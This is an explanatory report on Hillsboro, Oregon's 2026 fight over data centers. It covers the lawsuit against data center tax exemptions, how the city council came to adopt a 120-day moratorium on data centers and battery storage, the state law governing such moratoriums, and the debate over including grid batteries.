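The city still publicly maintains that staff had no choice. Patrick Preston told the Oregon Capital Chronicle, in an article that Philomath News republished, that it "would not have been legal" to reject applications that met state requirements before the pause. That addresses the complaint that the city should have refused the applications because the tax breaks were bad policy, but not the lawsuit, because the petitioners dispute that the applications met those requirements.

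The city could still use the defense to argue that the approvals were clerical, because staff had no discretion, and that a writ of review is therefore the wrong procedure. If the court agreed, the petitioners would be left with their backup claims. But the findings about the local economy suggest that the approvals did involve discretion, because somebody has to judge whether an investment will "significantly enhance" that economy.

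The city could also argue that part of the lawsuit came too late. The petitioners say they filed within 60 days of each final decision, but by their own dates, four contracts were more than 60 days old on June 22: two for the SI POR03 companies (77 days), one for Flexential (68) and one for Adobe (61). The petitioners may be counting from the approvals in late May and early June, which were well within the limit.

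The county has said less. *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court* (Bartholomew, 2026) reported that county spokesperson Sarah Cagann said the county reviewed the applications "consistent with the law" and would not comment further on a pending case. Nvidia, Adobe and NTT did not immediately respond to the Capital Chronicle, and Dropbox declined to comment. Just after the filing, Willamette Week reported that the city and county had not responded in court. Later coverage does not describe any formal answer, so their legal defense may turn out quite different from these statements.

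### Where the case stands

The case was before a Washington County judge by July, according to Courthouse News' *Paradise paved*. The petitioners had asked for an immediate stay, which would pause the local proceedings while the court considered the case, but there is no public sign that the judge granted one. Their three lead lawyers scheduled an online briefing for August 25 to give an overview of the case and take questions, according to 1000 Friends of Oregon's *Data Center Lawsuit Updates* (2026).

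No ruling, settlement or dismissal appears to have become public by early December 2026. *Our impact*, 1000 Friends of Oregon's web page about its legal cases, lists only the June filing for this lawsuit. The page is weak evidence about the autumn because it also describes an October 23 deadline in another case as still to come. There may also have been hearings or filings that neither the petitioners nor the press publicized.

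### What a win would change

If the petitioners won on every claim, the court would annul the contracts and approvals for all 17 applications. The companies would then owe ordinary property tax on whatever they built or installed, unless they qualified for another tax break. Most of the extra revenue would be years away. Only Adobe's exemption begins in 2026. Nvidia's begins in 2027, and the first NTT exemption begins in 2036.

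A win would not recover tax that data centers have already avoided or cancel exemptions from earlier years. Wiser told the Capital Chronicle that the companies would never repay that money, "so the idea is to block the agreements going forward."

The lawsuit also would not stop anyone from building, even if it succeeded. Courthouse News wrote that officials had approved 17 new data centers, but the petition challenges only tax exemptions, and the city handles land use applications separately. A company that lost its exemption could still keep its permit, though it might decide to build less or go elsewhere.

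Companies could apply again after the state pause ends if the program and Hillsboro's zone still exist. They could do so only for work they had not started, and for no more than three years. Reapplying would be little help to a company that needs to install servers in 2027. NTT, whose contracts look the most vulnerable, would have the most time to try again.

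## How did the council come to vote for a moratorium, and who opposed it?

In April 2026, the Hillsboro council asked staff for a work session on ways to pause data center development, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers*, a web page of questions and answers. That was two months before anyone sued over the tax breaks. Over the next three months, hundreds of residents came to council meetings, a state senator lost her primary, and some people called for the mayor's removal. On July 27, business groups and three unions argued against the moratorium, but the council approved it unanimously.

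### The farmland bill

A fight over farmland had already made data centers a political issue in the area. In February, state senator Janeen Sollman, a Hillsboro Democrat, was promoting Senate Bill 1586, the Oregon JOBS Act. It would have expanded the urban growth boundary, which limits how far the Portland area can spread, to include 373 acres of rural land north of Hillsboro. It would also have designated about 1,400 more acres for future industrial use and expanded tax credits for semiconductor and biotech manufacturers, according to *Hillsboro will not get more industrial land for high tech, data centers* (Figueroa, 2026).

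Sollman presented the bill as a way to attract factories. In *Senate District 15 Newsletter*, Sollman (2026) announced that the city and Metro, the Portland area's regional government, supported the bill and that it prohibited stand-alone data centers. But companies could still have built a data center as an "accessory" to a factory, research facility or logistics warehouse, and opponents distrusted that wording. Some residents who were otherwise allied with council president Rob Harris distrusted it too. In *Testimony in Support of SB 1586 with Proposed Amendments*, Harris (2026) backed the bill but asked legislators to clarify the data center language because it had raised concerns in Hillsboro.

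Almost 90% of nearly 900 pieces of testimony opposed the bill, according to 1000 Friends of Oregon's *Grassroots effort defeats controversial urban growth boundary expansion and corporate tax breaks*. The group had campaigned against the bill, but OPB's *Oregon senators court tech development near Hillsboro over farm group objections* (2026) also reported that opponents submitted most of the written testimony. 1000 Friends said the bill would have put more than 30 farms out of business.

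Sollman dropped the bill on March 3, citing the feedback and the little time left to pass it. Nellie McAdams, who runs the Oregon Agricultural Trust, told Figueroa that people did not want development that "doesn't result in jobs and destroys farmland". Residents soon made a similar complaint about data centers inside the city.

### Tax deals and a primary upset

The 17 applications for tax breaks followed. Anger grew after The Oregonian reported that some of the exemptions extended decades into the future. Oregonian reporter Mike Rogoway said in KLCC's radio interview *Just say no to data centers* that even local activists had paid little attention to the industry until very recently.

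The city first defended the applications. Rogoway recalled that Mayor Beach Pace posted an Instagram video presenting them as economic development. A City of Hillsboro (2026) bulletin offered "key details" missing from social media, including that each application covered no more than five years. This was accurate, but it did not address the complaint that some of those periods would not start until the 2030s or 2040s.

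On May 19, Sollman lost the Democratic primary to Myrna Muñoz, an educator and democratic socialist. Muñoz led by 5.5 percentage points two days later, according to Willamette Week's *Myrna Muñoz Unseats Sen. Janeen Sollman in Key Democratic Primary* (2026). VanderHart (2026) described the race as a referendum on data centers, and Sollman seemed to agree. In Willamette Week's *Data Center Backlash Decided an Oregon Senate Race in the Silicon Forest* (2026), she said that she had knocked on 2,700 doors and that voters overwhelmingly wanted to talk about data centers, with some asking, "Why do you love data centers?"

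Sollman's record on data centers was mixed. She had co-sponsored a 2025 bill to hold them accountable for their energy use, but Muñoz attacked her for Senate Bill 1586, and its withdrawal had not undone the damage.

Sollman had also angered labor unions by opposing unemployment pay for striking public workers, and the teachers' union by supporting a plan to change school funding. Progressive groups that she had alienated then paid for ads about data centers, probably because they thought the subject would win votes, whatever their own reasons for wanting her to lose. The result is therefore better evidence of what worried voters than of why the race became competitive.

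### The mayor's absence and the June meetings

The effort to recall Mayor Beach Pace was loud but not well organized, and nobody appears to have filed a formal recall. An online petition started on May 9, *Recall Mayor Beach Pace*, accused her of breaking her environmental promises but didn't mention data centers. It had just 81 signatures in late June. The T-shirts calling for her recall at that month's council meetings were more visible.

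Mayor Pace was away from mid-May until late June. She had scheduled a closed session for May 26 so the council could get legal advice on the tax break applications and House Bill 4084, according to the City of Hillsboro's *City Council Schedules Special Meeting to Get Legal Advice* (2026). Harris, who led the council in her absence, said Pace was on a family vacation planned more than a year earlier and had previously missed only one meeting in eight years. But in Bartholomew's *Hillsboro mayor's absence looms large in heated data center discussions* (2026), council member Olivia Alcaire said Pace should have joined by Zoom and described her as friendly to data centers and the tech industry.

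More than 200 people attended the work session on June 2, which lasted over four hours. One shouted that Sollman's defeat "should be a lesson to you guys," Bartholomew reported. Speakers urged the council to declare an emergency and sue the state, raise taxes and fees on data centers, or study their effects. The council decided to continue the discussion a week later.

The June 9 session lasted five hours and included no public comment. By the end, the council had agreed on a list of things for staff to study, including how to start a temporary moratorium, but had not yet decided to adopt one.

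Data centers came up during public comment at the regular meeting on June 16, though they were not on the agenda. Council member Cristian Salgado began filming a resident who was criticizing social media posts by Salgado and Harris. The meeting became so heated that Harris ended it early. The next day, council member Elizabeth Case called for Salgado to resign, while Salgado said he had only streamed a public meeting. The council members were arguing about each other's conduct, not about whether to pause data centers, and six weeks later they voted unanimously for the moratorium.

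### From a list of options to a vote

The council held another work session on July 21 and enacted the moratorium six days later. The table compares the City of Hillsboro's June 9 list with the schedule the city published after the vote.

| What the council asked staff to study on June 9 | Plan after the July 27 vote |
|---|---|
| Steps to start a temporary moratorium | In force from July 27 |
| A separate zoning category for data centers, and tighter limits on where they can go | New rules in summer and fall 2026 |
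| Closer review of utility and environmental effects during permitting | In summer and fall 2026, a new requirement that developers confirm utility service before applying |
| Reports on environmental and economic effects | Work to begin in summer and fall 2026 |
| Additional development standards | Winter and spring 2027 |
| Changes to the community service fee | Winter and spring 2027 |
| A fund to help households below 110% of the area's median income with utility bills | Winter and spring 2027 |

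The moratorium began as one option among many and became the council's first action. The council put the tax items last, although the tax breaks had brought many people to the meetings. This order was practical because the state had already paused new enterprise zone exemptions for data centers, while companies could still file land use applications under the old zoning rules.

### Why the city gave one day's notice

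The city announced the special meeting on Sunday, July 26, and held it the next morning. Bartholomew reported that Pace opened by explaining that the city had given only a day's notice to keep tech companies from rushing to file applications before the moratorium began. Rogoway remembered her saying more bluntly, "We did this to get around the tech industry." Rogoway was quoting from memory, and the interview transcript is automated, so Pace's exact words may have been different.

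Rogoway gave the same explanation and said the city had to give at least a day's notice. The council had good reason to worry, because when legislators gave data centers three months' warning of the pause on tax breaks, companies used the time to file 17 applications in Hillsboro.

The moratorium was only a partial surprise, because anyone who followed the council knew from April that it was interested in a pause, and the city's website said from June 11 that staff were looking into one. Some companies may have acted on this. By the city's figures, five sites were under construction or seeking permits in early June, and at least seven were by the time of the vote. The increase doesn't show why those companies filed when they did, but it suggests that a longer notice period could have allowed more projects to file before the moratorium.

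### The case for a pause

Rogoway listed residents' complaints about electricity and water use, pollution from backup generators, the tax breaks and the loss of industrial land, though he added that Hillsboro's data centers do not use much water. Daily Tidings' *Hillsboro Residents Push to Halt Data Center Expansion Amid Rising Power Costs* covered a residents' petition that also cited lost farmland and less money for public services.

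At the June 2 meeting, people were angriest about what they saw as the council's failure to act. City staff said the law required them to approve the tax breaks. Nicole Cook, a resident, replied that calling the projects legal and "just not up to you" was no way to run a thriving society. A carpenter who gave his name as Tino said the companies did not offer local training or career development. He said any company receiving a tax break should have to train people, hire locally and pay a livable wage.

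A land use moratorium could do little about most of these complaints, since it does not raise wages or cancel tax breaks. It better addresses the complaint about land, because a factory can't be built on a site that already has a data center. Tualatin Riverkeepers' *Data Centers*, a reply to the city's web page, compares 284 jobs at data center operators that receive tax breaks with the city's figure of 429 acres, or about two jobs for every three acres. The ratio is rough because the acreage includes unfinished sites and the job count leaves out operators without tax breaks, but the true ratio would have to be many times higher for data centers to be a major employer for their size.

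By July 27, supporters were making the more modest argument that the city needed time to gather facts. Most residents who testified wanted the moratorium, and one, who gave only the name Barbara, called such a pause "both prudent and ethical leadership". On the council, Pace said in the city's announcement that the moratorium would let Hillsboro "thoughtfully develop regulations" that balanced innovation, economic opportunity and quality of life. Harris and Salgado said the city needed to understand the effects of data centers and batteries before changing the zoning code.

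In its legal findings, the city said there were enough questions about data centers' effects on Hillsboro's environment and economy to justify studying them. It did not conclude that data centers harm either one, and it said that problems in other cities were not proof of problems in Hillsboro.

### The case against

Jen Little, vice president of public affairs at the Washington County Chamber of Commerce, called data centers "critical infrastructure" and said the city should consider a moratorium only after the usual planning processes finished, the people affected had a meaningful chance to take part, and the governor's data center advisory committee completed its work. That committee had first met in late February.

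The chamber had a point about participation. The council had discussed data centers for weeks, but businesses had one day to respond to the decision to enact a moratorium, and had to do so on a Monday morning. The city's web page had also described data centers as critical infrastructure for local manufacturing, health care and other industries. If these industries need more computing nearby, a pause could hurt companies the city wants to keep.

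The city answered that the public could comment during the moratorium, at a Planning Commission hearing planned for August and two council readings planned for the fall. It also promised rules that would allow data centers in ways that supported local industrial and manufacturing employers. The chamber's proposed sequence had a serious drawback, because companies could have kept filing under the old rules while the city wrote new ones. But the city could have held the same hearings and changed its code without a moratorium, if it accepted that some projects would apply under the old rules.

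The critical infrastructure argument is weaker against a 120-day pause than against a ban. Existing data centers kept running, and projects with applications already on file could go ahead. The argument would be stronger if the city extended the pause or a local manufacturer needed a large new data center quickly.

The Westside Economic Alliance, a business group, also opposed the moratorium, as did three unions representing electricians, carpenters and other workers. Bartholomew's report does not quote their testimony, but the unions had a clear interest in construction jobs. Building trades unions consistently want more jobs and more hours, according to Willamette Week's *Portland's Union Electricians Are Moving to Idaho at an Alarming Rate* (2026), and members of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers have been wiring Oregon's data centers for about a decade. Some electricians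 were already leaving the state, and the moratorium would pause another source of work.

Many critics count only permanent staff, which leaves these workers out. A steady supply of new data centers can amount to a long-term job for an electrician who moves from site to site. But the moratorium did not stop work at sites already under way, so most of its effect on construction jobs would come later, and only if new projects did not replace those sites as they finished. If anyone wanted to build factories on the same land, those would also need electricians and carpenters. Tino's testimony shows that not everyone in the trades defended the industry.

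Portland General Electric and clean energy advocates objected more narrowly. They asked the council to leave battery storage out of the moratorium, but the council included it.

### What changed the council's mind?

The city attributed the moratorium to land use planning and said the decision was separate from the state's pause on tax breaks. It could hardly have cited tax policy for refusing land use applications, so its explanation is weak evidence of what motivated individual council members. Pace acknowledged public pressure, saying the council had "heard the questions and concerns from our community".

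Rogoway considered the 17 tax break applications the specific trigger. He also said that the council's political makeup had changed, and that some members sympathized with residents from the start while others came around. Pace seems to have come around, judging by the difference between the Instagram video and her July 27 remarks.

The lawsuit is a less likely cause because the petitioners filed it on June 22, after the council had asked about a pause in April and put a moratorium on its list on June 9. The lawsuit may still have added to the pressure in July. One of the petitioners, Kipperlyn Sinclair, was on the council.

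Most of the pressure on the council probably came from anger over the tax breaks, and a moratorium was one of the few ways it could respond quickly. The council could not reverse the tax breaks by changing its zoning rules, but it could delay construction on any site that still lacked a land use application.

The primary probably influenced the council too, although no member appears to have said so publicly. It had shown that a well-known Hillsboro politician could lose over data centers, even after dropping the bill that caused the backlash. Later evidence suggests that many other Oregonians shared the opposition voiced by the crowds at council meetings. *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co* (Brannan, 2026) cites a statewide August poll in which 66% of Oregonians wanted cities to ban data center construction, and critics of the industry won several Washington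 County races in November. The council voted before the poll came out, but its members had already heard similar views at their meetings.

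## What does the moratorium forbid, and what law allows it?

Hillsboro's moratorium stops the city from accepting land use applications for new or expanded data centers and battery storage facilities, unless the facility would be a small part of a site with another main use. An Oregon law dating from 1980 requires a city to justify such a moratorium by showing either a shortage of public facilities or a "compelling need". Hillsboro said it needed time to study the facilities but did not conclude that they cause harm, and this is the most doubtful part of its legal case. Nobody appears to have challenged the moratorium as of early December 2026.

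### What the city refuses and what it still allows

The resolution covers data centers and BESS that would be a "primary use" of their site. According to the City of Hillsboro, that means a facility that accounts for any one of the following:

- more than 20% of the total square footage of the structures on the site
- more than 20% of the original construction value
- more than 20%, or 20 megawatts, of the site's contracted or available electrical service capacity

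Suppose two factories each want to add a server room. Including the new room, each factory would have 200,000 square feet of buildings that cost $60 million in total, and 8 megawatts of electrical service. One wants the room for its business records. The other wants a bigger one to run simulations of its products.

| | Records room | Simulation room |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 3,000 square feet (1.5%) | 10,000 square feet (5%) |
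| Construction value | $1.5 million (2.5%) | $6 million (10%) |
| Electrical capacity | 0.4 megawatts (5%) | 2.4 megawatts (30%) |
| Does the moratorium cover it? | No | Yes |

Both rooms serve only the factory around them, but the city would reject the second one because of its power use alone. Servers draw a lot of power for their size, so manufacturers are most likely to exceed the power limit.

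The 20-megawatt limit matters only at sites with more than 100 megawatts of service, because at smaller sites a facility reaches the 20% limit first. Without the 20-megawatt limit, a factory with 300 megawatts of service could add a 60-megawatt data center and still treat it as secondary. Opponents of Senate Bill 1586 had worried that companies could describe large data centers as "accessory" to something else, and a fixed limit makes that harder.

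The limit on construction value is less clear, because servers can cost more than the building that holds them. The word "original" suggests that the city counts the building but not equipment that the owner installs later.

Existing data centers can keep running, and companies that applied before the vote can go ahead. Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now* gives the city's July figures: 23 sites on 570 acres, of which 16 were complete and seven were under construction or in permitting. In June the city had put the 16 completed sites at 346 acres, so the other seven probably cover more than 200. (Rogoway told KLCC that about 60 acres were "on the drawing board", but may have left out sites where construction had begun.)

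The moratorium applies only to land use applications, so an operator can probably still replace servers inside an existing building. But a company that won a tax exemption in the spring and had not applied for land use approval by July 27 has to wait.

### Which rules apply to a project that had already applied?

Under ORS 227.178, Oregon's law on city permits, a city must judge an application by the zoning standards in force when the applicant first submitted it, as long as the application was complete then or the applicant supplied the missing information within 180 days. Rogoway told KLCC that Hillsboro also cannot turn away a company that has a permit but has not started building.

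So a company that filed on Friday, July 24, could build under the old code even if the council later prohibited data centers on that land, but a company that tried to file on Tuesday, July 28, could not. Once the moratorium ends, the second company will have to meet the zoning rules that the council approved in October. Those rules set out where the facilities can operate and how they must seek approval, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026).

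### What does state law require?

The rules for moratoriums are in sections 197.505 to 197.540 of the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute Chapter 197* (2025). Legislators found that moratoriums can hurt property owners and the housing and economic plans of other communities, but that limited ones may be "both necessary and desirable".

A city with a pattern of delaying or stopping permits must adopt either a formal moratorium or a strategy for dealing with strained public facilities. Rejecting a project because it violates the zoning code does not count as a moratorium, so Hillsboro can permanently limit data centers through its code without renewing a moratorium.

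Before adopting a moratorium, a city must do three things:

1. Notify the state Department of Land Conservation and Development in writing at least 45 days before the final public hearing.
2. Write findings that justify the moratorium.
3. Hold a public hearing on the moratorium and the findings.

The findings depend on the reason for the moratorium. One permitted reason is that new development would cause a shortage of public facilities. The state's Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA), which hears challenges to local land use decisions, has considered moratoriums based on shortages of roads, sewers and water systems. This reason would have suited Hillsboro poorly, because the city says its water treatment plant can supply 41.7 million gallons a day, while demand peaks at around 30 million. Electricity is a bigger concern, but it comes mainly from PGE, a private company, and may not count as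 a public facility under this law.

The other permitted reason is a compelling need, and Hillsboro's timetable shows that the city used this one. Bartholomew reported that city attorney Chad Jacobs cited a 120-day cap in state law, which applies only to moratoriums based on compelling need. A city with a shortage of public facilities must instead adopt, within 60 days, a program to correct it, and its moratorium can then last another six months.

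To show a compelling need on urban land, a city must make at least five findings, based on "reasonably available information":

1. Existing rules cannot prevent "irrevocable public harm" from development in the affected area.
2. The moratorium is narrow enough not to restrict the supply of housing, commercial and industrial facilities unreasonably.
3. Other ways of achieving the same goal are unsatisfactory, for reasons that the city must state.
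4. The harm from not having a moratorium outweighs the adverse effects on other local governments, such as a shift in demand for development.
5. The city has enough resources to finish the necessary changes to its rules while the moratorium is in effect.

Hillsboro can reasonably argue that its moratorium is narrow. It applies to data centers and battery storage, allows small ones on sites with another main use, and lets development proceed at seven data center sites. Developers can still apply to build factories and warehouses.

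The requirement to finish the work in time may be harder for Hillsboro to meet. The city reassigned staff to write the new rules and warned that scheduled work on its housing code might slow down. In 1990, the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals accepted similar evidence from the coastal city of Bandon, including a statement that the city had hired more staff, according to *Moratoria*, the board's digest of its rulings. But Hillsboro planned from the start to adopt only its first set of changes, on where the facilities can go, within the 120 days. It scheduled the development and design standards for winter and spring 2027. The first set may be enough, since the law accepts "interim or permanent changes".

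Adam Capage of Renewable Northwest, an energy advocacy group whose members include battery developers, raised a related problem at the July 27 meeting. He said that staff had a work plan for data centers, "as required by state statute", but that the group had seen no similar plan for batteries (Capage, 2026). The law requires a "work plan and time schedule" only on rural land, but a city with no plan for batteries would struggle to show that it could finish new battery rules in time. The timetable Hillsboro published after the vote covers both data centers and batteries.

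### Did Hillsboro show a compelling need?

According to the City of Hillsboro, the findings raise "potential questions and concerns" without concluding that the facilities cause harm. That fairly describes what the council knew, but it fits the law poorly. The council had to find that its existing rules could not prevent irrevocable harm, and then weigh that harm against the effects on neighboring governments, which is hard to do without first concluding that there is harm.

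Bandon's experience suggests how Hillsboro could answer this. Bandon had stopped residential development on 18 acres at Coquille Point, which it had zoned for housing but wanted to acquire for a park. The Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals ruled that a city could show irrevocable harm based on how new houses would affect such a plan and how unusually well the land suited it, without showing that the houses themselves were harmful. The board also said that a city need not collect evidence that would be unreasonably difficult, expensive or slow to produce. It affirmed a moratorium there, as Richardson (1991) noted in a Court of Appeals opinion after the landowners appealed.

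Hillsboro could similarly argue that each new data center takes scarce industrial land that the city might want for factories, and that this is hard to undo once the building is up. This argument would not depend on what the pending studies find about pollution or power. It is stronger for data centers than for battery storage, which usually needs less land.

However, the board found that Bandon had not sufficiently explained why its existing rules were inadequate, because the city's findings did not mention the limits those rules already placed on housing. Hillsboro had more evidence that its rules were inadequate, since its code had no category for data centers and let staff approve them in most industrial zones.

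A more recent case is less encouraging for the city. In *Kovash v. Columbia County* (Ryan, 2015), LUBA invalidated a 120-day moratorium on marijuana facilities. The county wanted to wait for new state regulations so that it could write its zoning rules once instead of twice, but the board ruled that administrative convenience was not a compelling need. The county had said that zoning could deal with the odors and safety risks it was worried about, and it had already had about 14 months to write rules for medical marijuana dispensaries. In an earlier case, the board had said that the law shows a "clear legislative preference for proceeding by way of normal planning processes".

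An opponent could say much the same about Hillsboro. The city plans to deal with data centers entirely through zoning, and it had years to write the rules. It already knew how to restrict data centers, because it had done so in some newer industrial areas.

But Hillsboro had a better reason than Columbia County not to rely on the normal process alone. Columbia County still had eight months to write rules for recreational marijuana businesses, because they could not lawfully open until January 2016. In Hillsboro, companies could file at any time and stay under the old rules, so two months of public notice and hearings on a new code could have set off another rush like the one for tax breaks.

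Hillsboro's case therefore looks stronger than Columbia County's on the alternatives to a moratorium but weaker on harm, because the county at least said what harm it expected. A challenge would have had a reasonable chance of success, depending largely on how specific the findings were about land.

The resolution is still more carefully drafted than most. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a study of local moratoriums on data centers and energy projects across the United States, examined 348 texts in detail and reported that 59% did not define the use they regulated, 77% had no exemptions, and fewer than a quarter contained the findings that courts expect. Hillsboro's resolution has a numerical test, exemptions and findings, though Oregon law requires findings more detailed than a general statement of concern.

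### How could the city give only one day's notice?

According to Daily Tidings, an Oregon government must give 45 days' notice of the hearing and vote before it can take up a moratorium. This requirement applies to the written notice that a city sends to the Department of Land Conservation and Development. The moratorium law also requires a public hearing but sets no minimum public notice for it. Hillsboro announced its July 27 meeting on July 26, and Rogoway's statement that the city had to give a day's notice refers to that meeting.

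A city can therefore tell the state about a moratorium weeks before it tells local developers. When a city proposes a zoning change, the department must post notices online and alert people who have asked for them. The section on moratoriums does not require this, although a developer who asked the department might have found out about Hillsboro's plan.

Hillsboro had to notify the department by June 12 to hold a hearing on July 27. On June 9, the council asked staff to look into the steps for a moratorium, which left them three days to send the notice, unless they had already started after the council first raised the idea in April. The city's public announcements do not give the date of the notice. If the notice went out late, LUBA would have had grounds to invalidate the moratorium, because a city may not adopt one "unless it first" notifies the department.

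### How long can the moratorium last?

The initial 120 days ended on November 24, 2026. Bartholomew reported that the council could then extend the moratorium for another 120 days, while the City of Hillsboro said six months. The city is right, because the law limits the initial period to 120 days and each extension to six months. The council could choose a shorter extension, such as 120 days. In September, OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026) gave the six-month figure for a similar moratorium in Woodburn, a city south of Portland.

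To extend the moratorium, the city must give the state department at least 14 days' notice, hold another public hearing, and set an end date. It must also find in writing that the problem still exists and that the city is making reasonable progress. In April, council president Rob Harris suggested a renewable pause that would initially end when the governor's data center committee issued its report, according to the City of Hillsboro. State law did not allow such an open-ended pause, so the council had to use fixed periods.

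The law allows no more than three extensions of a moratorium based on a shortage of public facilities, but it sets no clear limit for one based on compelling need, like Hillsboro's. Hillsboro might therefore be able to extend its moratorium more than once, but it would have to show progress each time, which would become harder if it kept missing its own deadlines.

The council also cannot amend the moratorium while extending it. After a 2008 Court of Appeals decision involving Portland, the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals ruled that trying to do so makes the extension invalid. If the council later used an extension to lift the pause on battery storage but keep it for data centers, the whole extension could be invalid.

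The Portland Focal reported that the council would vote November 17 on extending the moratorium, and that a six-month extension would keep it in place until late May 2027.

### Has anyone challenged it?

No legal challenge to the moratorium itself appears to have become public by early December 2026. The lawsuit that 1000 Friends of Oregon and others filed in June is about tax breaks. The Washington County Circuit Court, which is hearing that case, cannot review a moratorium because the Oregon Legislature gave that authority only to the Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA).

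A company could have appealed to Oregon's Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA) without much difficulty. Anyone whose interests the moratorium "substantially affected" could appeal, even if they had not spoken at the hearing, and LUBA has accepted that landowners who can no longer develop their property as the zoning allowed meet this test. The board would have reviewed the city's record, accepted factual findings supported by substantial evidence, and checked whether the city had met the moratorium law's requirements. If the city had not, the board would have had to invalidate the moratorium.

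The deadline to appeal is strict, though. An opponent must file within 21 days after the decision becomes final, which is about August 17 for a July 27 vote. If nobody filed by then, the original moratorium is probably safe from appeal. Someone could still appeal an extension, but could not argue in that appeal that the city lacked evidence for the original moratorium. For an extension approved on November 17, the deadline would be about December 8.

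Companies may have decided that an appeal was not worth the trouble. In Columbia County, LUBA issued its decision 141 days after the county adopted its moratorium. By then the original 120 days had run out and the county had approved an extension. A similar wait in Hillsboro would have lasted until mid-December, after the October zoning rules had begun to apply to new applications, so a company that won its appeal could not have applied under the old code.

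## Why did the moratorium include battery storage?

Hillsboro's zoning code had no rules for battery storage, and the council wanted time to write some before anyone applied to build more. PGE and clean energy advocates objected that batteries serve a different purpose from data centers and help keep the grid reliable. The moratorium does not seem to have delayed any known battery project, partly because most of the batteries planned nearby are outside the city limits.

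### What a grid battery does over a day

A grid battery stores electricity rather than generating it. It charges when electricity is cheap, often overnight or when wind and solar farms are producing a lot, and discharges when demand and prices are high. Its power, in megawatts, is how fast it can deliver electricity, and its stored energy, in megawatt-hours, is how much it can deliver before it runs out.

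Portland General Electric's (PGE's) Constable battery in Hillsboro can deliver 75 megawatts for four hours, or 300 megawatt-hours. The utility's *PGE Energizes 475 MW of Battery Energy Storage to Boost Grid Reliability* (2025) says Constable and two larger batteries can together power about 300,000 homes for four hours. Constable's share would be about 47,000 homes.

Batteries deliver less electricity than they take in. In tests of its Coffee Creek battery near Wilsonville, PGE got back 88.3% of the electricity it put in, according to Portland General Electric's *2025 Annual Energy Storage Update* (2025). At that rate, the Constable battery would need about 340 megawatt-hours to deliver 300. Suppose electricity costs $30 per megawatt-hour overnight and $100 in the early evening. PGE would spend $10,200 to charge the battery and avoid buying $30,000 of evening power, saving $19,800 that day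 before counting the cost of the battery. To break even on the electricity alone, the evening price must be at least 13% higher than the overnight price.

The Coffee Creek battery takes four hours to charge and only two to discharge because of limits on its transformer, and PGE's traders said it could be difficult to find four hours of cheap power every day. In May 2025 they began using a California market that sets prices every five minutes. Batteries also help when supply and demand suddenly fall out of balance, which changes the frequency of the current. Coffee Creek responded to 30 such events between March and June 2025.

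### Batteries for the grid and batteries for one data center

The Constable battery is at a Portland General Electric (PGE) substation and serves the utility's customers in general. Aligned Data Centers is paying for a battery at its own Hillsboro campus, where a finished data center faced a wait of possibly years for full power. Energy-Storage.news' *Turning data centres from a ‘potential liability to a grid asset’* reports that PGE was concerned about the extra load at peak hours. The battery can supply 31 megawatts for two hours, or 43% of the data center's 72-megawatt demand at those times, so PGE can power the site sooner.

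Calibrant Energy, which is building and will operate the battery, says other customers pay nothing for it. PGE can use the battery when the grid is under strain. Calibrant also says the project will lower costs overall by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more hours of use. However, Calibrant has a commercial interest in the project, and the benefit depends on how the data center and battery run.

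It would have been hard for the council to define an exemption for batteries that serve everyone while pausing those that serve data centers. Aligned's battery, for example, exists to get one data center running, but it connects on the utility's side of the meter and PGE can control it. Calibrant said the planned connection switched between the two sides of the meter several times, a difference of 6 to 10 feet.

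Exempting all batteries would also have helped some data centers grow, because a site short of power could use a battery to get more power without a new building. A resident who opposed data center expansion could reasonably object to that, even if the battery itself caused no trouble.

### Where the batteries are

The only large batteries publicly identified inside Hillsboro are Constable and the one for Aligned. (Some older lists also include a 75-megawatt battery called Evergreen, but PGE confirmed that this was Constable's previous name, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Portland General Electric completes over 1.9GWh of BESS projects in Oregon*.)

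Two much larger batteries, Meadowlark and Nottingham, are planned near Sherwood, southeast of Hillsboro. Outside companies will own them and PGE will use them under long-term contracts, according to PV Tech's *Portland General Electric finalises agreements for 1GW renewables and BESS*.

The proposal closest to the city is Blackberry Grove, on 9.5 acres of unincorporated land. It would connect to PGE's West Union substation, across the road in Hillsboro, according to Blackberry Grove LLC's *Blackberry Grove Energy Storage Project* (2025). A neighbor's written testimony to the county (2025) names Jupiter Power as the developer.

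| Battery | Location | Capacity | Owner or developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constable | Hillsboro | 75 MW, about 300 MWh | PGE | Running since December 2024 |
| Aligned campus | Hillsboro | 31 MW, 62 MWh | Aligned pays; Calibrant builds and operates | Announced in October 2025 |
| Blackberry Grove | Just outside Hillsboro | Not final | Jupiter Power | County hearing in October 2025 |
| Meadowlark | Near Sherwood | 200 MW | Meadowlark Energy Storage | Due in late 2027 |
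| Nottingham | Near Sherwood | 200 MW | BrightNight | Due in 2028 |
| Coffee Creek | Near Wilsonville | 17 MW, 41 MWh | PGE | Running since November 2024 |
| Public Safety Center | Beaverton | 0.25 MW, 1 MWh | PGE | Running since September 2020 |

Hillsboro's moratorium does not apply to the sites outside the city. Washington County approved the Meadowlark battery in December 2024, according to Meadowlark Energy Storage's *Meadowlark Narrative* (2026). That document is an application to the City of Sherwood for the underground power line and access road the battery still needs. The county moved Blackberry Grove from staff review to a public hearing.

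Local opposition to Nottingham has mostly been about its power line. *Environmentalists say Washington County renewable energy project is too near national wildlife refuge* (Samayoa, 2026) reported that Tualatin Riverkeepers, one of the groups suing over the tax breaks, feared the line would cross an important resting area for migratory birds. BrightNight said the line would cross only a road and driveway belonging to the refuge, for about 19 feet.

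### The case for leaving batteries out

Bartholomew reported that PGE and Renewable Northwest asked the council to leave batteries out of the moratorium, arguing that storage was an important part of a reliable electricity system. Capage, who spoke for Renewable Northwest, said batteries already supported "energy resilience and affordable electric service in Hillsboro".

Renewable Northwest said it had helped counties in the region write battery standards and would support similar ones in Hillsboro. But it wanted the city to write them separately from the data center rules, once the city had enough staff and money, because batteries and data centers raise different questions. Capage said that without a work plan for batteries like the one for data centers, a "timely and thoughtful process" would be difficult.

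Renewable Northwest and PGE both have an interest in the outcome. Renewable Northwest's members include battery developers, and PGE owns batteries and wants more. Blackberry Grove LLC says PGE's 2023 resource plan called for roughly 200 to 300 megawatts of new storage each year through 2030.

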